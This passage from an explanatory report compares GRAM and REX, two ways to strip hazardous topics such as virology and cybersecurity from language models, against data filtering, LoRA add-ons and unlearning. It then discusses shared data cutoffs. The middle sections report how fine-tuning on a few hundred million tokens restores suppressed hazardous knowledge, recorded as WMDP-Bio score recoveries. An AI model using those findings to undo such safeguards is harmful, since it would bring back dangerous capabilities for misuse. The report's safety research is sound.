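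The first test of GRAM used children's stories with four removable topics. The table compares five versions of a model, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each. The scores are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.95 means the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data did after 95% of its training.

| Method | Training compute | Other stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, after attempts to restore it |
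|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with a LoRA add-on for each topic | 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched the filtered models with a fifth of the compute, and the gap was within the margin of error. Unlearning, which alters a finished model to suppress a topic, failed once the team fine-tuned the model on a few of the missing stories.

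In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering, but so did the LoRA add-ons, with the same training compute. A developer can therefore also get the fivefold saving without GRAM, by training one filtered model and adding each missing subject afterwards.

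GRAM also did better than LoRA in two other ways. Its modules worked well together, whereas the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another when the team switched on all four. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM reduced the compute ratio on removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that one run gives 16 versions, because each of the four modules can be on or off. Filtering would need 16 runs, although the main comparison covered only five versions.

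GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the team measured only how well the models predicted text, and doesn't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. All the versions are also the same size and learn from the same general text, so GRAM doesn't help when a small model and a large one need different quality filters.

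*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to already-trained models. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, and deletes the copies.

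On the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 points and changed MMLU by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the public version's WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 42.8%, and raised the score for the best of nine unlearning methods from 44.1% to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues avoid a new pretraining run, but comparisons with unlearning don't show how close REX comes to a model that never saw the hazardous text.

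### Where a shared cutoff is still useful

A provider has to remove some documents for everyone, rather than label them and let users decide. These include texts it has no right to distribute and personal data that the law requires it to erase. Publishing scores for dangerous content is also riskier than publishing quality scores, because anyone could sort the corpus by hazard score to find the most dangerous pages.

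Researchers also need shared cutoffs to compare models. If two teams train on different selections from the same corpus, they can't easily tell whether one model is better because of its design or its data. Because the two Olmo 3 models share a data mix, differences between them are easier to attribute to size. A provider can support such comparisons by naming one standard selection, and can still publish the scores for teams that want to set their own cutoffs.

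A standard selection also helps small teams that lack the compute for trial runs. Suppose ten teams with equal compute budgets would each have to use 8% of their training compute to find a good cutoff. By the reasoning of Theorem 5.1, a common cutoff is worthwhile if it wastes less than 7.2% of their compute on average. But in the earlier calculation for ARC-Easy, keeping the top 10% of the pool instead of the top 3% wasted more than half of the training compute. A provider could avoid much of this loss by running the search once for several model sizes and training budgets, then publishing a recommended cutoff for each.
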